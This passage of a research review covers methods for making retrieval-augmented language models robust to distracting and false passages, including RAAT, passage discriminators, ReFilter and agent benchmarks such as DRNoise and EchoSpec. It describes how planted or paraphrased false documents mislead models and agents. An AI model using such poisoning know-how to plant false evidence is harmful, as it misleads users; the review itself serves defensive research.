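Both varied mixtures beat exact matching, even on the test it was meant to match. Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts with few distractors teach the model to cite correctly sooner, and harder prompts then build on that skill. *DACL-RAG* (2025) likewise argues that gold passages help most early in training. However, Huang and colleagues' model scored 51.1 with the evenly spread mixture whether they sorted the prompts by difficulty or shuffled them, so the order hardly mattered.

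The evidence therefore doesn't support any general proportion of noise, and it supports matching training noise to the noise expected in use only as a starting point. Distractors from the system's own retriever are a sensible choice because they resemble the errors the model will meet. The amount of noise should probably vary across training prompts, including some easy ones, and a developer can choose it by testing on questions from the intended use.

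That choice should depend heavily on how often the search fails. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on highly distracting passages and included a gold passage in half of the prompts. Compared with training on ordinary search results, this raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 21.0% to 32.0% when the test prompt had no gold passage, but lowered it from 62.4% to 59.8% when it had one. By these figures, the noisier training raises overall accuracy if the search misses the gold passage for more than about 19% of questions (2.6 / 13.6). On PopQA, where the gain was 5.0 points and the loss 2.0, the threshold is about 29%.

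## Training on false and hardest-case passages: the RAAT method

Training on random passages, as in RetRobust, should give little protection against false ones. For a question about where the Oberoi Group has its head office, a passage that puts it in Mumbai is just as relevant as one that puts it in Delhi, so the model needs some sign other than relevance that Mumbai is wrong.

Several teams have therefore trained models on false passages with the true answer as the target. At each training step, one method, RAAT, also finds the kind of bad passage the model handles worst and trains on that kind.

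### A detector for altered passages

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, studied questions whose retrieved passages contradict one another. They used Longpre and colleagues' method to swap the answer in some of the five passages, so that one might name Michael Jordan and another Kobe Bryant. Their reader model was a small, 220-million-parameter version of Fusion-in-Decoder.

They added a discriminator, a one-layer classifier that estimates from the reader's internal representation of a passage whether the passage has an altered answer. The reader and the discriminator train together on the sum of three losses:

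$$L = L_{qa} + L_{bce} + L_{contra}$$

The first term penalizes a low probability for the correct answer, and the second penalizes wrong classifications of individual passages. The third contrasts altered passages with original ones so that the originals, which are more numerous, don't dominate. Because the discriminator and the answer generator share an encoder, what the discriminator learns about recognizing altered passages can also influence the answer.

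Hong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5. In one version they asked it to find the altered passages before answering, and in another they put the discriminator's predictions in its prompt. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions by the approximate share of passages altered.

| Reader | None altered | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 63.3% | 47.7% | 40.0% | 30.6% |
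| With the discriminator | 63.2% | 51.8% | 45.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2% | 45.0% | 37.8% | 24.2% |
| Asked to find altered passages | 54.2% | 45.6% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Given the discriminator's verdicts | 56.3% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 28.6% |

The discriminator raised Fusion-in-Decoder's score by 4 to 6 points when some passages were false, and barely lowered it when none were. But at the highest level of noise, it recovered less than a fifth of the loss. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% with no passages, which is higher than it scored with passages at that noise level, even when it was given the discriminator's verdicts.

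Some of this loss comes from missing evidence rather than misplaced trust, because swapping the answer in a gold passage also removes a correct source. At the highest level, each passage that contained the answer had a 75% chance of being altered. If a question had two such passages, the chance that both were altered was 0.75², or 56%. The reader then had only its stored knowledge, and Fusion-in-Decoder's closed-book accuracy was 14.7%.

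When a quarter of the passages were altered, the discriminator flagged 64.8% of the false ones, and 95.8% of the passages it flagged were false. Of the passages GPT-3.5 flagged on its own, only 32.3% were false, little better than the 25% expected from flagging passages at random.

### How RAAT chooses what to train on

Fang and colleagues developed retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT) on Llama-2-7B. They took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, kept those with at least two gold passages among the top ten results, and prepared four versions of each prompt:

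- the gold passage alone;
- the gold passage and a random one;
- the gold passage and a near miss, which is the best-matching result that lacks the answer;
- the gold passage and a false one, made by replacing the answer in one of the two gold passages.

The target is the true answer every time. For each version *v*, the model computes its loss on that answer:

$$L_v = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x_v, y_{<t})$$

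Here *x*ᵥ is the question with that version's passages, *y* is the correct answer, |*y*| is its length in tokens, and θ stands for the weights.

Ordinary noisy training lowers the average loss over a fixed mixture of passages. RAAT instead aims to lower the worst of the four:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{v} L_v\right]$$

The inner step finds the version with the highest loss. RAAT has only four versions to compare, so it can try them all. The outer step then changes the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training data *D*. Researchers first studied this kind of adversarial training mainly for image recognition.

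A model that always trains on the hardest version could become too specialized in it. Fang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the gap between the highest and lowest losses:

$$L_{ada} = L_{max} + w_{reg}\,(L_{max} - L_{min})^2$$

They also give the model a second task. An added layer has to classify which of the four versions it is reading, and *L* with the subscript "cls" is its classification loss. All four versions count towards this loss, including those that the answer loss skips. The complete loss is

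$$L_{RAAT} = w_{ada}\,L_{ada} + w_{cls}\,L_{cls}$$

The weights *w* are 0.1 for the gap penalty, 2 for the answer loss with its penalty, and 1 for classification.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the losses on the Oberoi question are 0.4 with the gold passage alone, 0.5 with a random passage added, 0.9 with a near miss and 1.4 with a false passage. The classification loss is 0.6.

1. The false passage gives the highest loss, so *L*ₘₐₓ is 1.4 and *L*ₘᵢₙ is 0.4.
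2. The gap is 1.0, so the penalty is 0.1 × 1.0² = 0.1, and the answer loss with its penalty is 1.5.
3. The complete loss is 2 × 1.5 + 0.6 = 3.6.
4. The update changes the weights to reduce this number, mainly by making "Delhi" more probable when a false passage says "Mumbai".

If the loss with the false passage later falls to 0.8 while the near miss stays at 0.9, RAAT switches to the near miss.

As written, the penalty also shrinks if the model does worse on the easiest version. In this example, raising the lowest loss by a small amount reduces the answer loss by 0.2 times that amount, while lowering the highest loss by the same amount reduces it by 1.2 times that amount. Training therefore pushes six times as hard toward lowering the highest loss.

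### Results by kind of passage

Fang and colleagues compared RAAT with several simpler ways of training the same model. The table gives exact match on 3,000 test questions.

| Training | Gold alone | Random added | Near miss added | False added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| Gold passages only | 74.0% | 72.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% | 69.6% |
| Top two search results | 73.4% | 74.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.7% |
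| RetRobust mixture | 73.8% | 73.0% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| All four versions of every question | 80.2% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| RAAT | 83.1% | 82.7% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.2% |

RAAT scores highest in every column, but most of its lead over RetRobust comes from including all four versions, which ordinary training can also do. Including them added 8.8 points to the average, and RAAT's other features added 2.5.

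RAAT was also no better at resisting false passages than ordinary training on all four versions. Adding a false passage lowered scores by 8.6 points for the model trained only on gold passages, 5.4 for RetRobust, 1.0 for RAAT, and 0.9 for the model trained on all four versions. RAAT was more accurate in general than ordinary training on all four, including on prompts with no bad passage.

Training on all four versions may outperform RetRobust partly because the model trains on each question four times instead of once. Accuracy with the gold passage alone rose by more than 6 points, which better resistance to noise can't directly explain.

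During training, RAAT mostly selected near misses and false passages, as expected if random ones are easy to reject. Removing the gap penalty lowered accuracy with random passages from 82.7% to 79.9% but slightly raised it with false ones, from 82.1% to 82.8%. The penalty therefore seems to keep training on hard cases from reducing accuracy on easy ones. Removing the classification task lowered the average by only half a point, which could be due to chance.

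The classification task may still have changed the model's internal representations. After RAAT, the internal vectors for prompts with a false passage formed a separate cluster, while those for the other three kinds of prompt stayed close together. In the models trained on gold passages or with RetRobust, the kinds of noise did not separate clearly. But the false passage in these prompts always contradicts a gold one, so the model could have learned to detect disagreement without learning to identify which passage is wrong.

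### Passages chosen to mislead

RAAT selects among fixed kinds of passage, whereas Amiraz and colleagues select individual passages by how strongly they distract a model. Their candidates come from two sources. The first is a search that looks for text close to the question but far from its answer. It subtracts the vector of the answer *a* from that of the question *q*:

$$E_{sub}(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

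*E_Q* and *E_D* are the networks that turn questions and documents into vectors, and λ sets how strongly to avoid the answer. The second source is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote passages that covered a related topic, described a hypothetical situation, or denied or hedged a wrong answer. One hedged answer was that the pyramids "may have been built" with a sloping embankment.

Half of the prompts in the training set, called Hard, contain one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones available. The other half contain five distracting passages. Llama-3.1-8B, as its earlier results showed, gained mainly when the search had missed the answer. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B usually gained in both cases:

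| Test questions | No gold passage, trained on search results | No gold passage, trained on Hard | Gold passage present, trained on search results | Gold passage present, trained on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.3% | 21.4% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| PopQA | 8.8% | 14.9% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 36.9% | 54.1% | 79.4% | 82.3% |
| WebQuestions | 20.7% | 35.0% | 55.1% | 58.7% |

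The model may have improved at least partly because it had more practice at answering from stored knowledge, not only because the passages were more distracting. Half of the Hard examples lack a relevant passage by design, which is probably a larger share than in the ordinary search results.

Another result supports this caution. Reranked search results contain more distracting passages than ordinary ones, yet training on them gave Llama-3.2-3B slightly lower overall accuracy on all four datasets. Training on a set with the same share of missing answers but with passages that are less distracting would help distinguish between the two explanations.

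### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Later work applies similar training to other parts of the system, such as the small model that some systems use to summarize retrieved passages for the reader model. Summarizing saves computation but can lose the answer. Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, trained such a summarizer on sets of passages after replacing the right answer with a wrong one in some of them. The target summaries drew only on passages that still contained the right answer.

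When the test supplied one gold and one false passage, training on the altered passages raised the reader's exact match from 47.7% to 49.1% on Natural Questions and from 68.8% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. The gain on PopQA was only a quarter of a point.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, train a model that scores passages, and leave the reader unchanged. They are concerned with questions that contain a mistake, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" A search for this question can return pages that share the mistake. The researchers call their method counterfactual risk minimization. They rewrite each training question *K* times with different false beliefs or distractions, and score a passage *d* by how often it still leads a language model *M* to the right answer *y*:

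$$s_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[M(\tilde{x}^{(k)}, d) = y\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the answer to the *k*th rewritten question is right and 0 otherwise. A small model then learns to predict this score in a single pass, and the system gives the reader the highest-scoring passages.

On Natural Questions rewritten this way, the method reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for an ordinary reranker and 48.0% for one trained on the same rewritten questions with simple yes-or-no labels. If the system declined to answer the lowest-scoring fifth of questions, its accuracy on the rest rose to 62.0%.

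The protection was specific to the types of error included in training. Removing false-premise examples from training lowered accuracy on false-premise questions from 50.2% to 45.4% but hardly changed resistance to unrelated distractions.

*NOVA* reports that two models stated about the same confidence with a gold passage and two false ones as with the gold passage alone, although their answers were less reliable with the false passages. The paper measures this mismatch as expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model states 90% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time, the gap on those questions is 0.3.

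The method trains a model to judge each passage, then judge whether the passages agree, and then give an answer with a confidence. When passages conflict, the model should fall back on its stored knowledge, because it can't reliably determine which evidence is true. A drawback is that it then discards the gold passage along with the false one. Training on about 2,000 examples reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average error from 0.41 to 0.27, which is still slightly above 0.25, a level the paper describes as unsatisfactory.

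Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, label each training example by whether memory, the passage or both support the correct answer, and drop examples where neither does. They collect misleading answers by having three models debate the question, then penalize the trained model for giving them:

$$L_{UL} = -\log(1 - p)$$

Here *p* is the probability of a token in the wrong answer. When *p* is 0.8, the penalty is 1.61, and when *p* is 0.1, it is 0.11. Huang, Sun and colleagues report that models resist misleading passages better after this training. They also found that this kind of training can make a model end its answers too early, so they added a term to discourage this.

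Reinforcement learning has given weaker results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, rewarded Qwen3.5-4B for correct answers that repeated none of the false or manipulative text mixed into its search results. The share of responses that met this standard rose from 22.5% to 26.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model already answered 84.9% of the questions correctly, so most failures were correct answers that also repeated bad text. The check also covered the model's written reasoning, so a response could fail for mentioning a false claim while weighing it.

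### What could reveal a false passage?

In RAAT's experiments, a correct passage always accompanied the false one. It is less clear what a model could learn from a single false passage that contradicts its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues describe a standard division of knowledge conflicts into those between a passage and the model's memory, those between passages, and those within the model's memory. Success at resolving conflicts between passages does not imply success when a passage conflicts with memory.

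The earlier calculation of learned odds shows the difficulty. With *r* and *m* again standing for how often the passage and memory are right, and *w* for the passage's wording, the odds in favour of the passage when only one source is right are

$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{passage right})}{P(w \mid \text{passage wrong})} \times \frac{r(1-m)}{(1-r)m}$$

If someone changes only one name on a genuine page to another plausible one, the wording is about equally likely in both cases. The first fraction is then close to 1, so the wording doesn't help, and the model can only compare how reliable its passages usually are with how reliable its own answer is.

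Conflict among passages shows that at least one of them is wrong. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that answered only from a shared store of notes. The models repeated a single false note in 97% to 99% of cases when nothing contradicted it. When a true note was also present, they gave only the false value in 15% of cases, though they often mentioned both. That figure rose to 42% when there were three or more false notes and one true one.

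A system can also search for evidence against the premise of a question. *FVA-RAG* (2025) does this and reports accuracy of about 80%, 6 to 9 points higher than two earlier methods. The search helps only if the collection contains a correction.

**Implausibility** is a second sign that a passage is false, though ClashEval showed that it is less useful for catching subtle errors. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that models followed their stored knowledge more when a passage was less plausible. This tendency also makes models less likely to accept true reports of surprising events.

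The third is **confidence in the stored answer**, which a tester can estimate by asking the model the same question several times. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures it with semantic entropy, which is high when the answers differ in meaning. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact is still true. For facts that change over time, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found that resistance to a passage depended more on how often the fact appeared in the model's training data than on how often the fact had been revised. A model may therefore be least likely to abandon a well-known fact that is out of date.

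The answer a model should give depends on the task, even if the model reads these signs perfectly. One test passage in *FIDES* (2026) describes Ottawa as the capital of Australia, and the benchmark counts "Ottawa" as correct, whereas RAAT's target would be "Canberra".

### Marks left by artificial errors

Training on false passages can appear to solve this problem if the artificial errors are easy to recognize. Hong and colleagues found that 27.5% of the swapped passages they examined no longer fit their context. One credited the founding of Victoria's Secret to "Patrick Denham, and to his wife Gaye Raymond", although the real founder was Roy Raymond.

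Hong and colleagues' discriminator may depend on marks that the alterations left in the text. It judges each passage separately, so at test time it can't detect a contradiction between two passages. Its reader answered only 14.7% of the questions from stored knowledge, yet the discriminator caught nearly two-thirds of the altered passages with few false alarms. Recognizing a wrong answer may be easier than recalling the right one, but marks in the text seem more likely to explain much of this success. Hong and colleagues argue that the discriminator doesn't rely on shortcuts because it also helped on TriviaQA, but they had altered those passages in the same way, so the same marks could have been present.

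To make more realistic errors, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite passages to support a different answer. None of the rewritten passages they checked had the mismatch. At the highest level of noise, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 16.0% with rewritten passages, compared with 22.7% with simple swaps on the same questions. A discriminator trained on rewritten passages again caught over 60% of them, and more than 96% of the passages it flagged were flagged correctly.

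The instructions for this test told GPT-4 to write in "a completely different style" from the original, so the discriminator may have learned to recognize the style of a language model. If so, it could miss a person's honest mistake and flag a language model's accurate summary. The discriminator had to train on both simple swaps and rewritten passages to handle both.

Learning to look for signs that a passage is false could make a model trust a careful forgery more. Suppose that passages are right 90% of the time and the model's memory is right 40% of the time, so the odds favour the passage by 13.5 to 1 when the two disagree. Suppose also that a mismatch appears in 27.5% of false passages and 1% of genuine ones. If the model finds a mismatch, the odds that the passage is right fall to about 1 to 2, and the model should reject it. If it finds none, the odds rise to about 18 to 1, so the model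 trusts a forgery without a mismatch more than it would have without checking.

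## Whether stronger models still need noise training

Researchers developed most of the noise-training methods on models from 2024 or earlier, usually with no more than 13 billion parameters. If stronger models already ignore bad passages, developers could train them on ordinary search results and skip the extra work of noise training. The main evidence for this view comes from Ding and colleagues, who reran several of the methods on older and newer models.

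### The main recipes on newer models

Ding and colleagues trained two generations of Llama and Qwen models with one Wikipedia passage per question, then tested them with the top five search results. They compared six ways of choosing the training passage:

- gold only, dropping every question for which none of the top 20 results contained the answer;
- gold where available and the top result otherwise, which keeps every question;
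- the top result;
- a random pick from the question's own search results;
- a passage retrieved for another question;
- the RetRobust mixture of top, low-ranked and random passages.

They also tested two methods that change the loss. One was RAAT, which trains on the hardest kind of passage. The other was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes uneven performance across kinds of passage:

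$$L = \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta \, \text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

Here *R*ₑ is the average loss with one kind of passage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives exact match averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and WebQuestions.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 34.8% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| Gold only | 35.6% | 41.4% | 36.2% | 38.4% |
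| Gold where available | 39.3% | 46.0% | 38.7% | 40.8% |
| Top result | 41.7% | 49.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| Random pick from the results | 41.1% | 48.3% | 39.4% | 40.7% |
| Another question's passage | 39.8% | 45.9% | 38.3% | 39.7% |
| RetRobust mixture | 40.7% | 47.8% | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| RAAT | 40.6% | 44.3% | – | – |
| IRM | 46.7% | 46.9% | 37.7% | 40.6% |

On Llama-3-8B, simply training on the top search result beat every more elaborate method. RAAT led RetRobust by 11 points in the RAAT paper's own tests, which always supplied a gold passage. With ordinary search results, it had no lead on Llama-2 and trailed by 3.5 points on Llama-3. Ding and colleagues conclude that elaborate training matters much less as models improve.

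They support this with the best method's relative gain over the worst. On TriviaQA, they report that this gain shrank from 14.65% for Llama-2 to 4.36% for Llama-3. In percentage points, the gap fell from 7.4 to 2.5.

Most of the shrinkage in the averages comes from IRM, which led by 5 points on Llama-2 and fell behind on Llama-3. About 3 of those points came from WebQuestions, which has only 278 test questions. When IRM, RAAT and the gold-only row are excluded, the gap between the best and worst choice of passage grows slightly, from 2.3 points on Llama-2 to 3.3 on Llama-3.

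### What happened with only gold passages

The reported gaps for Llama-3 also leave out the gold-only model. On Natural Questions, the reported gap is 7.9% in relative terms, from 41.13% for IRM to 44.38% for top results. But the gold-only model scored 35.19%, far below the 43.37% for random picks. With that model included, the gap is 10.7 points on Llama-2 and 9.2 on Llama-3, so it hardly shrank. The study therefore shows that elaborate noise adds little to ordinary search results, which already contain bad passages, but not that training on clean passages is enough.

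Dropping questions left the gold-only model with less training data, which could also explain its result. Keeping those questions and pairing them with the top-ranked passage raised the average by 4.7 points on Llama-3 and 2.4 on Qwen2.5. None of these added passages contained the answer, so they work like injected noise, but they also enlarged the training set. To separate the two effects, researchers could drop the same number of questions at random.

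Another experiment avoids much of this problem by varying the passages within each prompt. Llama-3 averaged 45.5% when trained with three gold passages per question and 47.0% when trained with three passages picked at random from the search results. The same change raised Llama-2 from 42.0% to 43.8%, so imperfect passages helped the newer model about as much as the older one.

These random picks are on topic and may contain the answer, which makes them much milder noise than passages retrieved for another question. Their success therefore doesn't show that any text would work. The tests were also mild, because they used only ordinary search results. RetRobust had helped almost entirely against random passages, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether newer models still need protection from those.

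### Does size help?

Ding and colleagues also compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions. It has no column for gold-only training, which they did not run at these sizes.

| Model | Gold where available | Top result | Random pick | RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.6% | 25.5% | 24.6% | 25.0% |
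| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1% | 29.9% | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.5% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 35.9% | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 39.2% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 46.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.9% | 39.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Gold passages worked better than random picks for models with up to 3 billion parameters. Random picks worked better for most larger models, which Ding and colleagues attribute to those models' greater robustness. Llama-3-70B was an exception, with gold passages ahead by 1.1 points here and 0.7 on HotpotQA, though random picks were level or slightly ahead by F1.

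The choice of passage did not become steadily less important as model size increased. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between the best and worst choice was 3.1 points for the smallest model and about 1 point for all the others. For Llama-3, the gap was 3.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.3 at 70 billion.

A model's strength also depends on more than its size. When trained with top retrieved results, Llama-2 scored 40.2% at 7 billion parameters and 40.4% at 70 billion, while Llama-3 scored 44.4% at 8 billion. The changes between the two generations raised the score much more than a tenfold increase in parameters did.

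### Confidence and attention

To explain why newer models might need less help from training, Ding and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama-2 was slightly more confident in its wrong answers (95.8%) than in its right ones (93.8%). Llama-3 was more confident in its right answers (97.5%) than in its wrong ones (91.3%).

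Despite this improvement, training on random picks still helped Llama-3. Its confidence in wrong answers fell to 83.6%, and the gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers grew from 6 to 13 points. A model can also fail to use the information in its own probabilities, as GPT-4o did in ClashEval.

Ding and colleagues also examined how much attention each layer gave each passage for one example question. The untrained model gave little attention to the passage with the answer and got the question wrong. After training with top results, random picks or IRM, the middle layers focused on the right passage. One question can't show how common this is, and the training for all of these models included imperfect passages.

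### Is filtering inherently difficult?

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) are less optimistic. In *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, they argue that judging relevance is hard for transformers and that ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to teaching it.

Liu, Lin and Liu give the example of a text in which Alice and Bob are running and Bob is exhausted, followed by the question of how Bob feels. To see that "exhausted" is relevant, a model has to connect it with "Bob" in the text and with both "Bob" and "feel" in the question. Attention compares tokens only in pairs, so the model needs several layers to combine this information. They adapt an earlier result on problems that require matching three items, which suggests that the network's width, depth or numerical precision must grow with the length of the text.

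The proof covers only a single layer, and the version for deeper networks is a conjecture. The example may not be that hard for two layers, since one could link "exhausted" to "Bob" and the next could compare the pair with the question. Liu, Lin and Liu also accept that a model like Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers, should be able to solve the problem in theory. This part of the argument therefore applies mainly to small retrievers.

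Their argument about larger models concerns fine-tuning, which changes the attention score between two tokens, *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, by adding a second term:

$$x_i^\top W x_j + x_i^\top \Delta W x_j$$

*W* comes from the original weights and Δ*W* from fine-tuning. For fine-tuning to filter noise, the Δ*W* term should be very low for irrelevant tokens. It should also be nearly the same for all relevant tokens, or it will distort how the model divides its attention among them.

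Attention weights depend on the exponentials of these scores. Lowering an irrelevant token's score by 5 divides its weight, relative to the others, by about 148. But raising one relevant token's score by 1 more than another's multiplies its relative weight by 2.7. If a model may change these weights by at most a share ε, the added term can vary across relevant tokens by only about

$$\ln \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

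which is 0.05 when ε is 5%. Liu, Lin and Liu argue that ordinary fine-tuning can hardly filter noise and stay within such a narrow range.

This assumes that the model should keep its original division of attention, although training might find a better one. Different heads could also specialize, with one filtering and another reading. Liu, Lin and Liu agree that this would be ideal but think fine-tuning can't change a model that much without making it forget other things. Yet trained models already contain heads with different roles, so fine-tuning might only need to adjust them.

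Their remedy passes the added term through a function *g* before adding it to the score:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \max(\xi \tanh x, \, x) & x \ge 0 \\ \min(\xi \tanh x, \, x) & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With ξ set to 5, values of 0.5 and −0.5 become 2.3 and −2.3, which separates relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply. Values of 2 and 3 become 4.8 and 5.0, which keeps relevant tokens close together. Above about 5, the function leaves values unchanged, so the model can still learn to favor some relevant tokens over others.

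The table shows average accuracy over five datasets when models are given the top five search results. The middle column is for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2% | 36.6% | 39.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% | 44.1% | 45.7% |

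The function added 1.6 to 2.6 points, while ordinary fine-tuning added 13 to 16, though some of that larger gain probably comes from practice at the task. When every weight was trained instead of using LoRA, the function still added about 2 points on prompts that mixed gold passages with distractors. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems effective but imperfect. Both versions were trained on prompts with distractors, so this experiment doesn't show whether a strong model needs them in training.

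Liu, Lin and Liu also found that putting the question before the passages improves accuracy without any training. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so when the question comes last, the model processes the passages without access to the question. Moving the question to the front raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 67.1% to 70.2% on prompts with gold passages and distractors. Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.2 points before fine-tuning but less than 1 point after it.

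### Building a filter into the model

Another approach adds a separate filter to the model. In Chen, Ke and colleagues' *ReFilter* (2026), the reader never gets the retrieved text in its prompt. A small network turns the passages into vectors, and a gate gives each passage token a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_j = \sigma(W_g^\top [C_j; h] + a)$$

*C*ⱼ is the token's vector, *h* is the reader's internal state after reading the question, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *W*_g and *a* are learned. A second learned weight depends only on the token's position. ReFilter multiplies each token's vector by both weights, sums the results and feeds the sum into one of the reader's late layers. Training leaves the reader's own parameters unchanged.

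ReFilter raised Llama-3-8B's average F1 score across four question sets from 30.3 with ordinary retrieval to 36.9, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 34.3 to 37.1. On medical questions, without any medical training, the gains were 1.5 and 1.0 points. When Chen, Ke and colleagues replaced one-third or two-thirds of the retrieved text with irrelevant medical articles, ReFilter lost less accuracy than the other methods they tested.

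ReFilter's gains look as large as those from Liu, Lin and Liu's function, or larger, but the baselines differ. The function was compared with a reader already trained with distractors, while ReFilter was first compared with an untrained reader. ReFilter led PRAG, a trained alternative that encodes documents as extra weights, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on the four question sets. In a small Qwen model, removing the gate lowered the average score by only 0.8 points and raised the HotpotQA score, so gating by relevance explains only part of the benefit.

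### Does reasoning reduce over-trust?

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could use that reasoning to check a retrieved passage. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 11 datasets, adding a random document, an unrelated chat or a distractor written to resemble the question. The models' results differed on MuSiQue's multi-step questions.

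| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Question-like distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0% | 68.0% | 16.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without distractors, and adding the random document barely changed that score, but adding the question-like distractor lowered it by 50 points. A model that does well on clean prompts can evidently still be misled by a distractor that resembles the question.

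The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, overstates the typical loss. It comes from a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model with that drop, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.8% on one tool-use test. Its arithmetic mean across the 11 datasets fell by 45%, from 48.5% to 26.8%.

Lee, Jo and colleagues also found that models wrote longer reasoning and made more mistakes when the distractor was more similar to the question. The longer reasoning may be a response to a harder problem rather than the cause of the errors, but it was clearly not enough to prevent them.

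They then trained three models on data with distractors, either by fine-tuning on written answers or by reinforcement learning. A third version also rewarded the model for identifying the useful information in its reasoning. The table gives the harmonic mean over all 11 datasets with question-like distractors.

| Model | No extra training | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and evidence |
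|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning on noisy examples made both Qwen models worse, which Lee, Jo and colleagues attribute to forgetting. RetRobust had a similar weakness on unfamiliar tasks. Reinforcement learning did better, but it improved the largest model by only 2.8 points, compared with 8.8 for the smaller Qwen.

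### Search agents and the first plausible answer

An agent that runs its own searches could check a doubtful claim against other sources. *DRNoise* (2026) tests whether agents do this on 100 research tasks. In one, the agent must find which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right company, but no single document names it as the answer. A second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking document that gives a wrong answer, in this case the wrong company.

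| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The records needed for the right answer were available in both versions. Agents searched less when the false document was present, and some gave the false answer even after finding records that contradicted it. Telling them to verify claims helped only partly. With different agent software, GPT-5.4 lost 48 points instead of 66, so the size of the loss also depends on the software around the model. The test is deliberately hard, because agents have to work out the true answer from the records, while the false document states its answer outright.

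Even true documents can mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

*DRNoise* divides the chance *d* that an agent gives the false answer into two parts:

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

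Here *r* is the chance that the agent finds evidence against the false claim before it stops. The chance of giving the false answer is δ₀ if it doesn't find that evidence and δ₁ if it does.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) give figures for a similar calculation in *EchoSpec*. They added one or more paraphrased copies of a false claim to Wikipedia and left the passage with the true answer in place. The table covers questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly before they added the copies.

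| False copies | Found the true passage | Gave the false answer after finding it | Gave the false answer without finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 26.3% | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |

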